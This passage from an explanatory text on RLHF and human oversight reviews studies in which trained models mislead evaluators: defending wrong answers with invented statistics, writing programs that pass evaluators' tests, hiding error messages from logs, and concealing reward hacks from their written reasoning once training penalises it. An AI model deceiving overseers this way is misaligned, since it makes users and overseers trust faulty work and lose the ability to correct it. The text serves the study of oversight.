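In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

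| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of answers to this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons of chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

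The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They put in no less effort after RLHF, since they again used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more believable statistics and quotations, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on running a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to recognize as wrong.

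Hurried labelling can't be the only cause, because the people whose judgements trained the reward model in the first row had no time limit, and the programming reward used no human labels. Wen and colleagues chose the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. Models trained on actual correctness did improve, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the flawed reward was responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of people's mistakes from the effect of errors in the reward model.

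The last column of the table shows that after RLHF, people approved most of the wrong answers to the reading questions. This is the most worrying result for correcting the reward with more labels, because more labels of this kind would strengthen the mistake, as with the boat that cuts a corner behind an island. More time or better evidence might bring the share of wrong answers that people approve back below half, but the study didn't vary time or evidence.

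*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The cost of judging longer work

Checking a program properly takes far longer than watching a robot for a second and a half. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each judgement of an answer to a reading question and $1 to $9 for each judgement of a program, paying the higher amounts when the judgement was correct.

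The students spent about nine minutes on each program, so comparing two would take 18 minutes. At that pace, 5,000 comparisons would take 1,500 hours and cost $22,500 at $15 an hour, compared with $36 for the same number of video comparisons in 2017. An agent's record can be much longer than one program.

The rate of $15 an hour comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each of 3,957 items, once without help and twice with help from a language model. Of these items, 746 were either agents' plans that might be unsafe or runs in which an agent might have been sabotaging its task.

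People who judge long work also disagree. In the programming task, the correlation between two evaluators' ratings was 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between their ratings and whether the program worked was lower, at 0.49.

Agreement is also weak evidence that a judgement is right, since people who miss the same thing can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a group of three in Shi and colleagues' data judged one item correctly and another wrongly. Picking the item on which the group agreed more would identify the correct judgement only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

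Some disagreement may come from questions on which people have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It suggests that people may have no preference among routine greetings or among factual answers, and proposes identifying such cases by asking the same person twice.

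### Getting help from another model

A language model could help people who lack the time to check everything. Shi and colleagues tried two forms of help. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

Without help, the majority verdict of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so always choosing whichever was right would have been correct on 78.0%. With help, the people's overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions). But on the items that the helping model got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% with Sonnet and 22% with Gemini.

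The same thing happened with agents' plans. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help but 81.2% or 84.9% with it, although those with help were better at recognising safe plans. These comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the difference. Still, they suggest a serious problem for reward correction, where the most important labels are those that contradict the model.

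In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written text with the help of an AI. Seeing the helper's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much, while seeing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. When people review an agent's work, a helper might similarly point out which files changed and which tests ran, and leave the verdict to the person.

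People can also give useful labels without knowing the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a disease but can say that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will pick the excluded option a third of the time, so if experts exclude 10% of its answers, its error rate is about 30%. Real experts exclude what they happen to know about rather than choosing at random, so this estimate can be off. Yin and colleagues used such labels to evaluate language models and to improve an agent system.

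### When people see only part of the run

An evaluator with unlimited time can still miss what the record doesn't show. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses feedback from people who see only part of a trajectory and guess the rest. In one example, an agent installs software and the person reads only the log, but the agent can add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −7, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. Not trying is worth 0. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. They therefore value such a log at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4 points.

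| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |

A reward model trained on this person's choices will favour hiding errors, which is the worst of the three. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent scores better by making people overestimate its performance more. If the person thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 71% of the time, showing errors would look better than hiding them.

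Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. If people assume that a log with little output means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print pages of unwanted detail. It gives up some true return to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues consider the case where each state always looks the same to the person. They prove that if a policy is best by such feedback but not by the true reward, it must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly best policy that the feedback ranks lower. More labels don't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number.

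An algorithm could take the person's beliefs into account. In the example, it would know about the 20% and treat the choice as a judgement of a mixture of 80% not trying and 20% hidden failure. But it would learn only that the mixture is worth −1.4 points. Not trying could be worth 0 and a hidden failure −7, or not trying could be worth −3.5 and a hidden failure +7, which would make hiding failures the best thing to do. Someone has to see at least some runs in full to tell these possibilities apart.

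Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four small cases with a simulated person whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. The correction found the best policy in three of them, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes, so far only in theory, a simpler way to describe them, as beliefs about the degree to which certain features are present, such as a robot having actually grasped a ball.

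### Training on what the model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is often the easiest place to notice a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal depended partly on this written reasoning.

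During the run, wording related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, the wording stayed about as frequent, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

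If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as their signs did, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The reasoning would still have mentioned most hacks, but anyone who judged the model's honesty by the 61% drop would have thought it was improving while unmentioned hacks quadrupled.

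This result shows that training on the visible part of a trajectory can change what the model reveals without reducing the underlying behaviour. Human labels could have the same effect if people reject runs that admit to a shortcut and approve similar runs that don't mention it. The experiment didn't test human labels, so it doesn't measure how often people would make this mistake.

Hiding the reasoning from labelers would remove this incentive, but it would leave them with less of the run to judge. A developer could instead keep the reasoning out of the reward and have other people check it for faults. If they find a shortcut, they can add a check on the agent's actions, such as whether it deleted a test, so that a penalty applies whether or not the shortcut appears in the reasoning.
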